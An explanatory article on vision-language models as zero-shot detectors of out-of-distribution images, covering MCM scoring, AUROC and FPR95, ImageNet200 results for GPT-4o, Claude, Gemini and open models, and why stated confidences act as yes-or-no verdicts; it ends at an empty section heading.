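# Generative vision-language models as zero-shot detectors of unfamiliar images

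## What counts as an unfamiliar image, and how similarity scores detect one

Out-of-distribution detection means identifying inputs that fall outside the categories a system is meant to handle. An ordinary image classifier with 200 categories assigns every photograph to one of the 200, whatever it shows, so the system needs a separate check on whether the image belongs to any of them. Researchers long based that check on classifiers trained on labelled examples of each category. A common starting point, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed in 2016, uses the classifier's highest class probability as a measure of familiarity. Vision-language models, which process images together with text, removed the need for this training. A user supplies the category names and applies a pretrained model as it is, which is called zero-shot detection. Since 2024, researchers have also tested general-purpose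 chat models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which take the image and the category names as a prompt and reply in words.

### Familiar relative to a list

Defining an unfamiliar image as one unlike the training data was workable for a classifier trained on ImageNet-1K, a fixed collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, but it works badly for models trained on much of the web. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of similar size, for near duplicates of test images that the field had treated as out-of-distribution. In ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of ImageNet objects, 3.1% of the test images had a near duplicate in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had one in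 the ImageNet training set. A version of CLIP trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches, but only 35% of those without a close counterpart.

When Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the training images most similar to the test images and retrained CLIP, most of its accuracy remained, so look-alikes don't fully explain its performance. Still, a test image may not be new to a web-trained model, and if the model is proprietary, nobody outside the company can check.

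The solution was to define unfamiliarity by the task. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) treats an image as familiar if its true class is among the class names the user supplies, regardless of what was in the model's pretraining data. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adopts the same definition for detectors built on CLIP, and *Reflexive Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Hwang, 2024) applies it to models that answer in text. The list of class names is the label set. An image is a listed image if its true class is in the label set ("in-distribution" or ID in the literature) and an outlier otherwise ("out-of-distribution" or OOD).

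Under this definition, whether an image is an outlier depends on the list of names. A photograph of a caracal is an outlier if the list doesn't include caracals, and stops being one once someone adds the name, even though the photograph and the model haven't changed. Changes of form don't make an image an outlier. A blurry picture of a dog still belongs under "dog", as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) note in *OpenOOD v1.5*.

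In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that a label set no longer describes what a pretrained model can recognise, and propose a boundary that differs from model to model. They compute the similarity between an image and the name of what it shows, and count the concept as recognised if the similarity exceeds a threshold. For each model, they set the threshold so that about 95% of 2,000 unrelated reference images stay below it for every concept name in the test. Across 37 models, recognition on the full set of 30,752 images ranged from 1.3% to 79.8%, so the same image can fall inside one model's boundary and outside another's. This boundary measures what a model can recognise, whereas a user with a fixed list wants to know whether an image shows something on that list. Failure to recognise an object can still contribute to errors on the user's question, because the model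 has less information for judging whether the object is on the list.

Labeling errors also make the label-set definition hard to apply to real photographs. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, found that in some of the older outlier collections, more than half of the images contained an object from a listed class. Images assigned to listed classes can be mislabeled too. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, re-examined 31,250 ImageNet test images from 625 classes and found no correct ImageNet label for 4.3% of them; another 37.9% showed objects from several classes. Some of the errors counted against a detector on such data are therefore mistakes in the labels.

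Outliers also differ in how hard they are to detect. A near outlier belongs to a class that resembles a listed one, such as a wolf when the list contains dogs. A far outlier, such as a handwritten digit or a close-up of woven cloth, resembles nothing on the list. Accepting either kind as a member of a listed class is a false acceptance.

### Two ways of putting an image and a list together

A contrastive model such as CLIP has one network for images and another for text. Each turns its input into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, in a shared space. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, attribute the method's success to the training objective, which pulls the vectors of a photograph and its own caption together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. To score an image, the program passes it through the image network and passes a short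 sentence for each class through the text network. It then computes the cosine of the angle between the image vector and each text vector, which gives one score per class. The image and the class names are processed separately until this comparison, so a user can compute the text vectors once and reuse them.

In a generative model, an image encoder converts the image into vectors, which enter a language model together with the prompt's instructions and full list of class names. The open model InternVL2-LLaMA3-76B, for example, joins the InternVL2 vision system to the language model LLaMA 3. The language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. The image and the entire list can influence each step. The output is text that may or may not contain a class name from the list.

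Both designs have an advantage over a classifier trained only on the listed classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a network trained to tell cats from dogs need not learn the features that distinguish an airplane from both. They trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. A detector that measured distance in the network's internal features did barely better than chance, because the features of dogs and cats overlapped. Broad pretraining supplies many of the missing features, though Li and colleagues found that it does so slowly for near outliers.

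### Maximum concept matching

The standard similarity score for contrastive models is maximum concept matching, or MCM, which Ming and colleagues introduced in the 2022 paper. For each class $i$ in a label set of $K$ classes, the method fills in a template, "this is a photo of a ⟨class⟩", and computes the cosine $s_i$ between the image and that sentence. A softmax then converts the cosines into positive shares that add up to one, and the largest share is the score:

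$$S(x)=\max_i \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

A low temperature $\tau$ exaggerates differences between cosines. If $S(x)$ reaches a threshold, the detector accepts the image and assigns it the class with the highest cosine. The user sets the threshold so that most listed images, typically 95%, pass.

This example uses two photographs, one of a bald eagle and one of a bucket, and a label set of three classes. Its numbers are invented.

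| Image | Cosine with "bald eagle" | Cosine with "tree frog" | Cosine with "school bus" | Score at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald eagle (listed) | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.357 |
| Bucket (outlier) | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.337 |

For the eagle, the three exponentials are 1.297, 1.185 and 1.150, and dividing 1.297 by their sum gives 0.357. The same steps give 0.337 for the bucket, barely above the one third that three equal cosines would give. A threshold of 0.345 accepts the eagle and rejects the bucket.

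The highest cosine alone would have ranked the two images the wrong way round, since 0.27 exceeds 0.26. The softmax corrects this because, for small cosines and a temperature of 1, the score is approximately $(1+s_{\max}-\bar{s})/K$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average cosine. The score therefore rises with the gap between the highest cosine and the average. Ming and colleagues observed that outliers tend to have nearly uniform cosines across the listed classes, which gives them low scores. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the label set and a threshold that kept 95% of listed images, an average of 69% of outliers passed using the raw maximum cosine and 43% using MCM. On easy tasks, such as telling car models from scenery, the softmax made almost no difference.

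The score also depends on the temperature. At τ = 0.01 the bucket's score rises to 0.665, because the formula exaggerates a gap of 0.01 in favor of "bald eagle". Ming and colleagues proved that, above a certain temperature, the softmax does no worse than the raw cosine, under an assumption about how uniform the outliers' cosines are. They estimated that temperature at about 0.65 for one ImageNet test and used 1 in most experiments.

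Two more invented photographs show where the score works poorly. A golden eagle, a near outlier, might have cosines of 0.25, 0.17 and 0.14. Its score is 0.355, almost that of the bald eagle, so the detector accepts it. A bald eagle perched on a school bus, with cosines of 0.26, 0.14 and 0.26, scores only 0.346, although both objects are on the list. The second case shows what Li and colleagues regard as the basic confusion in this field, which is treating doubt about which listed label fits as doubt about whether any does. They demonstrated it on classifiers with trained output layers and did not test MCM, but the same confusion follows from MCM's formula because the softmax divides a fixed total among the listed classes.

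Detection gets harder as the list grows. Using a mid-sized CLIP model and the same four outlier collections, Ming and colleagues found average false acceptance rates of 0.3% with 10 ImageNet classes on the list, 33% with 100 and 43% with 1,000. Wording also affects performance. Averaging the text vectors of five templates instead of using one lowered the rate for a larger CLIP model from 38% to 35%, and Lee and colleagues found that detectors of this family withstand image noise much better than changes in phrasing. MCM is still the usual reference point, and *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) cites it as representative, but later contrastive detectors add names of things that are not on the list and often do better.

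### Measuring a detector

A threshold turns a score into a decision, and which images are misclassified depends on the threshold. AUROC measures how well the scores separate listed images from outliers without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a random listed image scores higher than a random outlier, with ties counted as one half. Suppose three listed images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two outliers score 0.7 and 0.4. Of the six possible pairs, the listed image scores higher in four, lower in one and the same in one, so AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Papers often report AUROC as a percentage.

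FPR95 is the share of outliers that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept at least 95% of listed images. For example, if 19 of 20 listed images score 0.60 or more and one scores 0.20, a threshold of 0.60 accepts 95% of them. If 3 of 10 outliers also score at least 0.60, FPR95 is 30%. If a second listed image drops to 0.20, the threshold must drop to 0.20 as well, and the detector then accepts every outlier that scores 0.20 or more. A few odd listed images can therefore determine the result. This makes the 4.3% of images without a valid label in Kisel and colleagues' recount a concern, because an error rate of that order would account for nearly all of the 5% of listed images that the detector can reject.

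The meaning of a published FPR95 value also depends on which class the paper treats as positive. Ming and colleagues treat listed images as positive, which gives the definition above, but Zhang and colleagues treat outliers as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of listed images that a detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of outliers. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

The other two measures concern a model's confidence in its classifications, and Kim and colleagues compute them only on listed images. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and seven are right, the gap is 0.2. If it gives ten more at 60% and six are right, the gap is zero, and the ECE across all twenty answers is 0.1.

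A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that gives every answer 75% confidence and is right three times in four has an ECE of zero. AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, measures how well confidence separates them. It is the average of the error rates for the most confident answer, the two most confident answers, and so on up to the full set. Suppose a model gives four answers and one is wrong, so its accuracy is 75%. If the wrong answer is the least confident, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and AURC is about 0.06. If it is the most confident, the error rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and AURC is about 0.52. Kim and colleagues report ECE multiplied by 100 and AURC by 1,000.

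### The ImageNet200 benchmark

Much of the evidence on generative models comes from a benchmark originally designed for conventional classifiers, which is part of Zhang and colleagues' evaluation suite, OpenOOD v1.5. Its label set is 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and it includes five collections of outliers.

| Collection | Role | Contents | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet200 | Listed | 200 ImageNet classes | 9,000 |
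| SSB-Hard | Near | 980 classes from the larger ImageNet-21K | 49,000 |
| NINCO | Near | 64 classes, every image checked by hand | 5,879 |
| iNaturalist | Far | Species from the natural world | 10,000 |
| Textures | Far | Surface patterns in 47 categories | 5,160 |
| OpenImage-O | Far | Varied photographs from Open Images | 15,869 |

These counts come from Kim and colleagues, who print the last two the other way round. They almost certainly swapped the two headings, because the original Textures collection has only 5,640 images, according to *Beyond Perceptual Distance* (2024). The sizes matter because SSB-Hard is much larger than the other outlier sets. In the quarter of the benchmark that Kim and colleagues sampled for their main experiments (23,031 images), it contributes 11,770 of the 20,831 outliers, so any result for "all outliers" mostly reflects SSB-Hard.

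Zhang and colleagues grouped the collections into "near" and "far" by how hard they were for existing detectors. They report that ImageNet's classes were too diverse to group by semantic distance, although Kim and colleagues describe the split that way. A small network trained on the 200 classes, with its highest class probability as the score, had an AUROC of 83.3% on the near collections and 90.1% on the far ones. The order of difficulty can differ for other detectors. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes listed, Textures was the hardest of the four collections on which Ming and colleagues tested MCM, even though OpenOOD counts it as far.

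### What a model that answers in words might add

MCM compares an image only with the names on the list, while a generative model can also use names that aren't on it. When shown a caracal from NINCO, InternVL2-26B identified the animal in its explanation and answered that none of the 200 classes applied. That is a better reason to reject an image than cosines that are all middling. A model that could tell the two eagles in the invented example apart and then check the list would handle the golden eagle correctly.

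Generative models do not always recognize images better than contrastive models, however. Kisel and colleagues put all 1,000 ImageNet class names into the prompt and mapped any answer outside the list to the nearest name on it. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o reached 76.4% accuracy on the original labels of the re-examined images, while the larger of two versions of SigLIP 2, a contrastive model, reached 84.1%. Corrected labels narrowed the gap, with GPT-4o at 82.4% and SigLIP 2 at 87.1%.

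The other attraction of generative models is that a prompt can include an explicit rejection option, such as "none of these classes", and explain when to use it. Contrastive detectors can imitate this with an additional sentence like "an unrelated object", but the model only compares that sentence's vector with the image and cannot apply the sentence as a rule about the other names.

AUROC and FPR95 need a continuous score to rank images. A contrastive model produces a cosine similarity for every class, but a generative model has no ready-made score. An answer of "tree frog" or "none of these classes" does not rank the images that received it. Researchers can use the model's token probabilities, if they have access to them, or prompt the model to write a confidence score. Kim and colleagues took the second approach and requested a score for each of the 200 classes.

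## Asking for a confidence in each of 200 classes

Earlier studies of stated confidence in generative models had asked only for the model's confidence in the class it predicted. A single number isn't enough for this task, because if the model rejects an image, that number applies to the rejection and the listed classes get no score. Kim and colleagues asked for 201 numbers per image, one for each listed class and one for the rejection option. They posted their study in October 2024 and published it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

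### The prompt

The prompt has four parts. The first tells the model to classify the image into one of 201 options and give each option a confidence. The second explains when to answer "none of these classes": if the model can't place the image in any listed class, if it isn't sure whether the image belongs to one, or if the right answer would need a name that isn't on the list. The third requires every option to receive a confidence between 0 and 100, with at least one above zero, and the prediction to be the option with the highest confidence. The fourth gives two sample answers, one for an image from a listed class and one for an outlier.

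Each of the last three parts addresses a problem that arose without it. When the prompt offered only the 200 class names, the model often responded to outliers by giving the object's real name or declining to choose a class. Both responses are sensible, but neither produces a score, so the researchers added the rejection option and explained it.

The guidelines address answers in which some models predicted one class but gave another the highest confidence, gave zero to every option, or skipped part of the list. The sample answers were meant to fix the format, but when given only one, models tended to copy it whatever the image showed. Adding a second sample, for the opposite case, reduced the copying. In a test on InternVL2-76B, the guidelines and samples together cut the number of failed answers by nearly 90%.

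The prompt doesn't require the confidences to add up to 100. Kim and colleagues found that dropping this requirement led to better-formed values and better predictions, especially for outliers. The model therefore gives 201 separate ratings and can rate two classes highly at once.

The wording of the rejection option doesn't quite match how the benchmark scores answers. A model that can't make out a blurred bald eagle follows its instructions if it answers "none of these classes", but the benchmark counts that answer as an error because bald eagles are on the list.

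Asking for so many numbers is also expensive. For InternVL2-76B, each prompt uses 5,350 text tokens and 256 image tokens, and a complete answer takes about 1,900 more. Sending 4,170 queries cost the researchers $73 with GPT-4o, $193 with Gemini Pro 1.5 and $228 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested only part of the benchmark because of cost, time and the companies' rate limits.

### From 201 ratings to one score

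The score has almost the same form as maximum concept matching, with stated confidences in place of cosines. Let $c_i$ be the confidence the model states for option $i$, $Y$ the set of listed classes and $r$ the rejection option. A softmax turns all 201 values into shares, and the score is the largest share that goes to a listed class:

$$S(x)=\max_{i\in Y}\frac{e^{c_i/\tau}}{\sum_{k\in Y\cup\{r\}}e^{c_k/\tau}}$$

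The conference slides by Kim and colleagues illustrate the answers with a list of three classes. The last column below applies the formula to their numbers, using a temperature of 20 to keep the result readable.

| Image | Airplane | Bird | Cat | None of these classes | Score at τ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane (listed) | 92.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.97 |
| Outlier | 0.0 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 95.8 | 0.01 |

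For the outlier, the exponentials are 1.00, 1.06 and 1.17 for the listed classes and 120.30 for the rejection option. Dividing the largest class value, 1.17, by the sum of all four, 123.53, gives a score of 0.01. Without the rejection option in the denominator, the same image would score 0.36.

The rejection option separates this score from maximum concept matching. It can lower the score, but the maximum is taken only over the listed classes. If the model follows the guidelines and predicts "none of these classes", that option has the highest confidence, so no listed class can have a share above one half.

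Kim and colleagues don't state which temperature they used. At a low temperature, almost any clear lead produces a score near 0 or 1, and most models' stated confidences were already close to the extremes. The exact formula seems to matter little, since AUROC changed by less than 0.1 points when they compared it with two alternatives on InternVL2-26B, using a later version of the prompt with extra class names.

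### Results on ImageNet200

The main test used a quarter of the ImageNet200 benchmark, sampled so that each class kept its share. That gave 23,031 queries, 2,200 of them with listed images. The researchers tested three proprietary models, GPT-4o (the August 2024 version), Gemini Pro 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and several open models. For comparison, they ran the ViT-B/32 version of OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. They scored each generative model only on its valid responses.

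| Model | Valid responses | Accuracy on listed images | NINCO (near) | SSB-Hard (near) | iNaturalist (far) | Textures (far) | OpenImage-O (far) | All outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 89.8% | 92.08 | 81.41 | 97.58 | 95.85 | 97.17 | 88.50 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 91.9% | 88.8% | 89.03 | 77.40 | 97.73 | 95.61 | 96.45 | 85.74 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 100% | 87.4% | 85.31 | 78.36 | 92.49 | 89.62 | 90.68 | 83.54 |
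| GLM-4v-9B | 89.0% | 69.4% | 79.23 | 74.35 | 83.01 | 83.45 | 83.11 | 77.86 |
| InternVL2-76B | 97.4% | 88.3% | 72.27 | 62.39 | 95.57 | 91.62 | 90.12 | 74.14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.4% | 86.1% | 72.18 | 58.09 | 94.93 | 94.28 | 89.71 | 73.69 |
| InternVL2-26B | 62.7% | 90.2% | 58.32 | 52.51 | 81.26 | 85.56 | 74.16 | 61.63 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 71.6% | 2.5% | 50.85 | 48.95 | 50.05 | 59.26 | 49.23 | 50.11 |

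The last six columns give AUROC as a percentage. The table leaves out an eighth generative model, QWEN-VL-Chat, because fewer than 1% of its answers were valid.

GPT-4o had the highest AUROC on all outliers, at 88.50, followed by Gemini Pro 1.5 at 85.74 and OpenCLIP at 83.54. The other generative models all did worse than OpenCLIP, so answering in words did not in itself improve detection. OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 is also a modest baseline, since larger contrastive models and better scoring methods for them existed by 2024.

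Most of the differences come from the near outliers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat OpenCLIP on iNaturalist and Textures and came within a point of it on OpenImage-O, but Claude's AUROC fell to 58.09 on SSB-Hard, not much better than chance. InternVL2-76B showed the same pattern, with 95.57 on iNaturalist and 62.39 on SSB-Hard. Both models could tell that a plant didn't belong to any of the listed classes, but they often failed when the outlier resembled one of those classes.

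GPT-4o also had trouble with SSB-Hard, scoring 81.41, only three points above OpenCLIP. Gemini Pro 1.5 scored a point below OpenCLIP. Some of these errors may be due to how finely the collection divides its classes. For example, one of its outliers is a photograph labeled "boar", and the class list includes "pig".

SSB-Hard also has the most influence on the final column, because AUROC on the combined outliers is the average of the five separate values weighted by collection size. If the five collections counted equally, GPT-4o would average 92.8, Gemini 91.2 and OpenCLIP 87.3. Claude would average 81.8, slightly above GLM-4v's 80.6, although GLM-4v leads it by four points in the final column. Which of those two is the better detector depends on whether near or far outliers are more common in use.

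The models rank somewhat differently on FPR95, where Claude does better than OpenCLIP despite its lower AUROC. On all outliers, FPR95 was 23.5% for GPT-4o, 33.0% for Gemini, 49.0% for Claude and 61.4% for OpenCLIP. It was 100% for GLM-4v, InternVL2-76B and LLaVA, which reflects their two-valued scores more than their ability to recognize outliers.

Detectors built on classifiers trained for the 200 classes did about as well as the better generative models. Kim and colleagues quote leaderboard results for one such detector, AugMix+ASH, which trains on altered copies of the photographs and prunes the network's internal activations before scoring. It reached 85.74 on NINCO, 80.00 on SSB-Hard and between 92.51 and 95.81 on the far collections. Its average, weighted by collection size, is about 85.5, level with Gemini and three points behind GPT-4o. Unlike GPT-4o, which needed only the class names,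 AugMix+ASH needs labeled training images.

Models that accurately classified images from the 200 classes weren't always good at detecting unfamiliar ones. InternVL2-26B had the highest accuracy in the table, at 90.2%, but an AUROC of only 61.63. Claude's accuracy was close to OpenCLIP's, but its AUROC was ten points lower. A model can recognize all 200 classes well and still assign one of them to almost any similar object outside the list. Kim and colleagues found no clear-cut relationship between the two abilities, although models that were better at classification were usually better at detection.

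Gaps of a point or two in this table shouldn't count for much. On a smaller sample of 4,170 queries, GPT-4o scored 89.85 instead of 88.50 with the same prompt. Gemini's scores changed between versions of the study by Kim and colleagues. In the first version, it scored 88.09 on all outliers, almost level with GPT-4o, and 81.39 on SSB-Hard. Both versions report the same number of valid responses and the same accuracy, which suggests that the researchers rescored the same answers.

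### Do the results hold on the same images?

Each generative model failed to give valid responses for a different set of images, so the models in the table were not all scored on the same images. GPT-4o gave no valid response to 14.5% of the queries. If those were mostly hard images, part of its lead over OpenCLIP would come from leaving them out.

Kim and colleagues checked this by scoring OpenCLIP only on the 19,689 images that GPT-4o had answered validly. OpenCLIP's AUROC rose from 83.54 to 84.32, so the easier selection of images explains about 0.8 points of the five-point gap, and GPT-4o still leads by just over four. On SSB-Hard, OpenCLIP's result barely changed. The check makes the comparison fair, but a user still has to decide what to do with the images that GPT-4o left unanswered.

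A stricter check used only the 5,707 queries to which all seven generative models in the table gave valid responses. The researchers also ran most of the models on CIFAR10, a benchmark of very small photographs with only ten listed classes, such as airplane, cat and truck.

| Model | ImageNet200, each model's valid responses | ImageNet200, 5,707 shared queries | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.50 | 86.44 | 98.26 |
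| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 85.74 | 82.09 | not tested |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 83.54 | 81.69 | 95.98 |
| GLM-4v-9B | 77.86 | 74.92 | 67.79 |
| InternVL2-76B | 74.14 | 73.00 | 94.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.69 | 71.99 | not tested |
| InternVL2-26B | 61.63 | 65.14 | 96.66 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 50.11 | 50.57 | 93.66 |

The models rank in the same order on the shared queries, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the trends hold. This is true for GPT-4o, which still leads OpenCLIP by almost five points. Gemini's lead over OpenCLIP, however, shrinks from 2.2 points to 0.4, which is too small to rank them. On the SSB-Hard images in this subset, Gemini scored lower than OpenCLIP, at 69.57 to 73.01. The evidence that a generative model beat this version of OpenCLIP therefore comes mainly from GPT-4o.

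### Ten classes instead of 200

Most models scored much higher on CIFAR10. GPT-4o reached 98.26, although a third of its answers were unusable, and InternVL2-26B rose from 61.63 to 96.66. LLaVA rose from chance level to 93.66, and its accuracy on listed images rose from 2.5% to 83.5%. LLaVA could evidently do the task, but it failed when the list had 200 detailed entries.

Kim and colleagues take these results as a sign that generative models handle low-resolution images well, but note that having fewer and broader classes also makes the task easier. The experiment can't separate the two effects because the image size and the class list changed together. The outliers are also easier to detect, since 17,497 of the 38,318 in the sample are handwritten digits, which look nothing like an airplane or a cat.

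CIFAR100, the near collection in this benchmark, is a better test. GPT-4o scored 96.64 on it and OpenCLIP 91.60, while InternVL2-26B and InternVL2-76B scored lower, at 87.72 and 85.91. So the open models were still weak on near outliers when the list had only ten classes.

Two models did badly even on the short list. GLM-4v's AUROC dropped to 67.79, and QWEN-VL-Chat, which now gave enough valid responses to score, had an AUROC of 31.01. A value that far below 50 means the model usually gave higher confidence in a listed class to outliers than to images that belonged to the listed classes.

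### Model size and the order of the list

On ImageNet200, AUROC rose with model size within the InternVL2 family, from 56.94 at 4 billion parameters to 61.63 at 26 billion and 74.14 at 76 billion. Kim and colleagues describe this as a scaling law. Three models are few to establish one, and these differ in more than size, because each joins the vision system to a different language model (Phi-3-mini, InternLM2 and LLaMA 3). On CIFAR10, the 26-billion model scored higher than the largest one, 96.66 to 94.29. GLM-4v, with only 9 billion parameters, had a higher AUROC on ImageNet200 than any of the three.

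The order of the class names can affect a generative model, though not a contrastive one. To measure the effect, the researchers used GPT-4o to sort the 200 classes into groups such as birds, vehicles and musical instruments. They then ran InternVL2-26B on the 4,170 queries of the smaller sample with the class names in three new orders. For the first, they shuffled the names for every query. For the other two, they placed the group containing the correct answer at the start or at the end.

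Placing the correct group first raised accuracy and AUROC above the results with the original order, while placing it last or shuffling lowered both. Kim and colleagues infer that the model favors names that appear early. They suspect its training data are responsible, because the captions there tend to mention the objects in a picture near the beginning, but they didn't test this.

The gain isn't available in practice, since nobody can put the correct group first without already knowing what the image shows. The AUROC result is also hard to interpret, because outliers have no correct group and the researchers shuffled the list for them in every condition. An order that raises confidence only on images of listed classes will raise AUROC even if the model becomes no better at rejecting outliers. The drop in accuracy is more informative because it shows that moving a name in the list can change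 the answer for the same image. Anyone using such a detector should keep the order fixed between choosing a threshold and applying it.

### The reasons the models gave

In a separate run, the prompt also requested an explanation. Kim and colleagues print a handful of the answers, including several errors.

GPT-4o rejected a photograph labeled "centipede", which is a listed class. It gave a confidence of 80 to "none of these classes", 45 to "snail" and 40 to "centipede". Its explanation was that the image showed something like a millipede, which wasn't on the list. That would justify the rejection if the animal were a millipede, but it doesn't explain why "snail" got a higher confidence than "centipede".

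The label itself might be wrong in a case like this. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, examined the doubtful images among ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and confirmed 655 that show none of the 1,000 classes. In 358 of them, the object was a close relative of the labelled class, such as another species of the same genus.

GPT-4o made the opposite error with a green bird from OpenImage-O. It called the bird a lorikeet with a confidence of 94.72, citing a close resemblance in plumage and facial markings. It gave 8.65 to "toucan", 0.14 to "golden retriever" and 0.13 to "none of these classes". The explanation compares the bird only with other birds on the list and doesn't mention that it could be an unlisted species, which is consistent with the rejection option scoring lower than a dog.

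InternVL2-26B answered "spider web", with a confidence of 99.99, for a NINCO photograph of the spider *Araneus gemma*. Its explanation describes the spider correctly and adds that a web is visible in the background. The class list includes spider webs but not this kind of spider. If the web is really there, the model named a listed object in the picture, and the answer is wrong only because the benchmark labels the image by the spider. The same model rejected an image labeled "bucket", which is a listed class. It described a person in a swimsuit bending over a bucket, then stated that the picture didn't clearly show any of the 200 classes. In both cases the model found the relevant object but had trouble deciding which object to classify the image by.

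LLaVA's explanations suggest that it got only 2.5% of the listed images right because it named objects too generally to find them on a list of species and breeds. Given a junco, a small songbird on the list, it described the image as a bird and answered that a bird didn't belong to any of the 200 classes.

Kim and colleagues conclude that models which describe an image in more detail detect outliers better. The examples fit that view, but they are few and can't show what caused an answer. The required format puts the prediction first, then the confidences, then the explanation, so the explanation could not have influenced the confidences and may only be a plausible account of a choice the model had already made.

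### Newer models

All the generative models in this evaluation date from 2024 or earlier, and a search found no reruns of the task on 2026 models. In the closest later work, a classification study, Kisel and colleagues also tested newer open models, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, but their prompt had no rejection option and they added no outlier collections. They left out GPT-5 because problems with its API made testing unreliable.

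Rozumnyi and colleagues tested outlier detection in September 2026, but only with trained classifiers and contrastive models. They used a recent generative model, GPT-5.4, to describe images for their human annotators, but didn't evaluate it as a detector. It is therefore unknown how well current generative models would do on the 200-class task.

Their work provides a newer baseline for the two near collections. The classifier EVA02-L, paired with the best of 21 scoring methods for each collection, reached an AUROC of 96.7 on NINCO and 92.7 on SSB-Hard. GPT-4o scored 92.08 and 81.41 in 2024. The figures aren't directly comparable, because EVA02-L used all 1,000 ImageNet classes as its label set. It was also trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of SSB-Hard's outliers, so its training data probably included labeled examples of many of the classes that were supposed to be unfamiliar.

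## Why stated confidences behave like yes-or-no verdicts

Asking the models for 201 ratings between 0 and 100 could have produced a finely graded score, but Kim and colleagues found that most final scores were either 0% or 100%. The models typically rated one option 100 and all the others 0. InternVL2-76B produced almost no scores in between, while GPT-4o produced some. A score with only two values gives a user no more information than the model's choice between "one of these classes" and "none of these classes", which changes how to read the AUROC and FPR95 results.

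### AUROC with only two scores

Suppose a model scores an image 1 if it accepts the image as a member of some listed class, and 0 if it rejects it. Let $a$ be the share of listed images it accepts and $b$ the share of outliers it accepts. Now draw one listed image and one outlier at random. The listed image scores higher if the model accepts it and rejects the outlier, which has probability $a(1-b)$. The two tie if the model accepts both or rejects both, which has probability $ab+(1-a)(1-b)$. Since ties count as one half,

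$$\text{AUROC}=a(1-b)+\tfrac{1}{2}\big[ab+(1-a)(1-b)\big]=\frac{1+a-b}{2}$$

AUROC is then the average of the share of listed images accepted and the share of outliers rejected. A model that accepts everything or rejects everything gets 0.5.

Kim and colleagues report how often three models chose the rejection option for outliers in the smaller sample of 4,170 queries.

| Model | Outliers rejected | Outliers accepted | FPR95 | AUROC |
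|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-26B | 601 of 2,236 (26.88%) | 73.12% | 73.12% | 63.11 |
| InternVL2-76B | 2,039 of 3,671 (55.54%) | 44.46% | 44.46% | 75.30 |
| GPT-4o | 2,751 of 3,278 (83.92%) | 16.08% | 19.34% | 89.85 |

For both InternVL2 models, FPR95 equals, to two decimal places, the share of outliers that the model placed in a listed class, so their stated confidences added nothing to the yes-or-no verdict. InternVL2-26B's AUROC is low because the model assigned a listed class to almost three in four outliers.

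The study doesn't report the share of listed images each model accepted, so this section calculates those rates from the published tables using the formula. For InternVL2-26B, an AUROC of 0.6311 and a $b$ of 0.7312 give an $a$ of about 0.993. Of the model's 2,544 valid responses, 2,236 were for outliers, which leaves 308 for listed images. It must have accepted 306 of those and rejected two.

If the scores really have two values, this one acceptance rate should also reproduce the AUROC for each collection of outliers, and it does.

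| Collection | FPR95 | AUROC from the formula | AUROC reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 82.73% | 58.31 | 58.31 |
| SSB-Hard | 94.34% | 52.51 | 52.51 |
| iNaturalist | 38.03% | 80.66 | 80.66 |
| Textures | 28.86% | 85.25 | 85.25 |
| OpenImage-O | 47.91% | 75.72 | 75.72 |

The formula doesn't fit GPT-4o. If GPT-4o's scores had only two values, its AUROC and rejection rate would imply that it accepted 95.8% of listed images. FPR95 would then be 16.08%, but the reported figure is 19.34%. GPT-4o therefore gave some graded confidences that affected its results.

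Those gradations matter when choosing a threshold. If a user of GPT-4o is willing to lose 10% of listed images instead of 5%, the share of outliers accepted drops from 19.34% to 15.62%. For InternVL2-26B, it stays at 73.12%, because the model produces no intermediate score at which to set a stricter threshold. A user who wants it to accept fewer outliers has to change the prompt or switch models.

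### Why FPR95 jumps to 100%

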